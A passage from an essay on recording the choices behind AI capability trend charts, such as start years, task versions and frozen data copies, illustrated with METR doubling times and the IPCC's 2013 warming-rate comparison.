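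The data's producers already have the information needed for most of the fields. Everything in the record for METR's chart was public, although the facts were spread across METR's pages and several outside analyses. Refitting a trend from a different starting year takes little time when the data are open. Running old models on new tests is far more expensive, and assessors shouldn't be expected to pay for it. They can write "not measured" instead.

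#### Too much for readers

Few ministers will read a 12-row table under every chart, and they don't need to. The record can go in an appendix, with a two-sentence version in the caption:

*Doubling time: 131 days for record-setting models since 2023, mostly on software tasks (METR, version 1.1, January 2026). Starting in 2019 gives 196 days, and starting in 2024 gives 89.*

Even a one-line note can help. In a note to one of its charts, AISI states that the tasks in each domain are "representative subsets of our full suite". Readers then know that AISI selected the tasks, although they would also need to know how.

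Leaving the details out confuses readers too. Someone who follows the subject will find a doubling time of seven months in the Safety Report, four to seven months in coverage of the UN panel and 3.6 months in METR's November results. Without the starting year and the version of the tasks, the figures look like either contradictions or a steady acceleration, and both impressions would be partly wrong.

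#### Records that go out of date

AI data change faster than any yearly report can track. In its newsletter of October 8, 2026, Epoch AI said the upward trend on its capability index was continuing "unabated". Stewart and colleagues reported a new record five weeks later, and by then Epoch AI had also changed the index's method.

This is a good reason to keep a record. Dating a chart keeps it from misleading readers when the data change, because they can see it as a record of what the data showed at the time. A link to a live database isn't enough, because a reader who follows it a year later may find different numbers for the same models. Assessment teams should save a copy of the exact data and code behind each chart and give it a permanent address. Storing a table of a few thousand models costs almost nothing.

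A frozen copy will also preserve mistakes, such as FrontierMath's faulty problems. The authors should leave the copy unchanged and publish corrections next to it. In the next edition, they can apply the new method to the old data before adding new models. This separates changes due to the method from changes in AI itself, as in the IPCC's comparison of its 2013 and 2021 estimates.

An assessment also needs short updates, because freezing doesn't help a policymaker whose decisions depend on AI's current capabilities. By November 2026, METR's time horizon for the best public models was up to 27 hours, roughly ten times the figure in the Safety Report from February, though on different tasks.

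#### Ammunition for dismissing a sound trend

Listing the choices behind a chart could make the chart easier to dismiss, because anyone who dislikes the result can point to the list and conclude that the researchers could have gotten any answer they wanted.

Climate science has faced exactly this. In its 2013 report, the IPCC gave a warming rate of 0.05°C per decade for 1998–2012, against 0.12°C for 1951–2012. People who doubted global warming made much of the slower rate. The IPCC pointed out that 1998 was unusually hot because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, and it also gave the rates for 15-year periods with slightly different starting years:

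| Period starting in | Warming per decade |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.13°C |
| 1996 | 0.14°C |
| 1997 | 0.07°C |
| 1998 | 0.05°C |

Moving the start back by two years nearly tripled the warming rate. The alternative trends weakened the claim that warming had stopped by showing how much it depended on one starting year. They did not end the public argument, but they gave journalists and officials a quick way to check the claim.

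Reporting which choices don't matter helps in the same way. If someone argues that frontier compute seems to grow fast only because Epoch AI counts ten models, a record can show that any group size from 5 to 20 gives almost the same growth rate. Critics can then focus on choices that could change the answer, such as whether to include the AlphaGo models.

I worry more about the opposite misuse, in which an author could list several harmless alternatives, leave out the damaging one and call the trend robust. Honest authors can also leave it out by accident. Even the long list of decisions in the immigration study by Breznau and colleagues left most of the variation unexplained, so a one-page list will miss things. Open data is the best protection, because a critic can then run the missing analysis and publish it.

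A record also makes it harder to use uncertainty about a growth rate as an argument against the growth itself. The slowest alternative in METR's record is a doubling every 196 days, and the upper end of METR's original confidence interval for that period is 223 days. Even at a doubling every 223 days, time horizons would have tripled every year.
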